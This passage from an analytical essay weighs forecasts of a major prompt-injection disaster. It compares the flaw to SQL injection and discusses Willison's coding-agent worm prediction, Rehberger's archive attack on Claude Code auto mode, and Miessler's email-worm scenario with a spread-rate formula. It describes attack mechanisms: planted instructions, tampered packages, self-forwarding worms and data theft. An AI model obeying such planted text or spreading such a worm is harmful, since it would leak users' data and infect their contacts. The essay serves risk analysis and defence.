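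The Heartland break-in came nine years after Forristal's article and was disclosed a year later. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, so a disaster with the same delay would begin around 2031. Four years without one would therefore not be reassuring, since Heartland had not yet been attacked in 2002, four years after Forristal's article.

I would not use this comparison as a forecast. People choose SQL injection because they know how it ended, and many other flaws from 1998 never led to comparable damage. There were also plenty of smaller thefts through SQL injection long before Heartland, so its record was never as quiet as that of prompt injection. Companies are connecting LLM products to their data much faster than they once built websites on databases, which could shorten the delay. But vendors have been working on prompt injection from early on, whereas many website owners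 ignored SQL injection for years.

The comparison shows that a known flaw can cause little damage for a long time and then cause severe damage, even when it has a complete fix, which prompt injection lacks.

### Willison's forecast for 2026

On a podcast in early January 2026, Willison predicted that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster within a year. He explains why in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). Programmers, himself included, let agents run with almost complete control of their computers and worry less each time nothing bad happens, a pattern known as the normalisation of deviance. The worst outcome he described was a worm made of planted instructions that infect a programmer's computer and then add themselves to any software packages the programmer can publish.

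He has admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, "and every six months it doesn't happen". In May 2026, after the Cline case, he wrote that the disaster still hadn't happened. In August, when Anthropic reported that 720 attacks on Claude Code had all failed, he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year, but wanted more independent confirmation first.

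*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) describes an attack by Johann Rehberger, who claimed it worked 80% of the time. Rehberger got Claude Code to unpack an archive containing a file with the same name as a standard part of Python, so an ordinary program later ran the attacker's file by mistake. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have done so. The demonstration was a successful attack on a coding agent, though not really prompt injection, because the model followed no planted instructions. Simon Willison agreed with Rehberger that such agents belong in an isolated environment.

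By early December, with a few weeks of the year left, Willison's forecast had not yet come true. The Cline attack used the mechanism he predicted (planted text, a coding agent and a tampered package), but it was not a disaster, only because the attacker chose a mild payload. The Hugging Face break-in made headlines but did not involve prompt injection. Willison never said how much harm would count, so a borderline case would be hard to judge, though neither of these seems borderline.

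The attack he predicted did not happen in any of the eight complete half-years between September 2022 and early December 2026. If the chance of such an attack was the same in each half-year, its 95% upper limit is 31%, by the same calculation as for the Mars rover's storms. If the chance was one in five, eight half-years without an attack would still occur about 17% of the time. The record is therefore evidence against a disaster being nearly certain in any given half-year, but it can't distinguish a remote danger from a substantial one. It is even weaker evidence about 2027, because agents now have more power than they did in 2022.

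### Miessler's worm

Daniel Miessler, a security writer who warned in 2023 about agents with too much authority, has made a forecast that is still open. *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published on 18 August 2026, describes an attacker who has spent months or years collecting email addresses and other places where an AI system might read a stranger's text. The attacker waits until enough people have connected an assistant to their mail, which Miessler expects in late 2026 or early 2027. By then, he thinks, freely available models will match the best commercial models of mid-2026 and help the attacker write instructions that get past current defences. Each hijacked assistant would send its owner's data to the attacker and forward the message to its owner's contacts.

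*The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Schneier and three colleagues, describes an experiment in which an infected email made an assistant copy the planted text and private data into new messages. The infection spread when the user sent those messages, but at a less than linear rate. An assistant that sends mail by itself could spread it faster.

Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many further assistants each spreading assistant recruits:

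R = c × a × s × u

Here c is the number of contacts it emails, a is the share of them with an assistant that reads incoming mail, s is the share of attacks that succeed, and u is the share of hijacked assistants that can send mail without a person's approval. The worm dies out if R is below 1, but if R is above 1 it grows until it runs out of new targets or somebody stops it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 200, a is 10%, s is 5% and u is 20%. Then R is 0.2, and the worm soon stops. If twice as many people have assistants and 60% of the assistants can send mail unsupervised, R rises to 1.2 with no change in the attack or the defences. With those higher values but a success rate of 0.09%, the figure for recent Claude models without auto mode in Trajectory Labs' test of coding agents, R would be about 0.02. Miessler's forecast therefore depends mostly on whether attackers can find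 instructions that work far better than those in the published tests. The value of u is already rising. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with an automated check, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its main consumer and team plans.

The emails sent to the attacker's list could also do damage even if the worm didn't spread. With the first set of numbers, a million emails would hijack 5,000 assistants directly, and the worm would add only about 1,250 more. Five thousand mailboxes at different companies might be enough to cause a major disruption.

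Miessler gives no probability and no final date, so events could confirm his forecast but hardly refute it. He also describes a smaller version in which the attacker uses stolen passwords without publishing anything. Victims would take much longer to discover this attack, and investigators might record it as ordinary credential theft.
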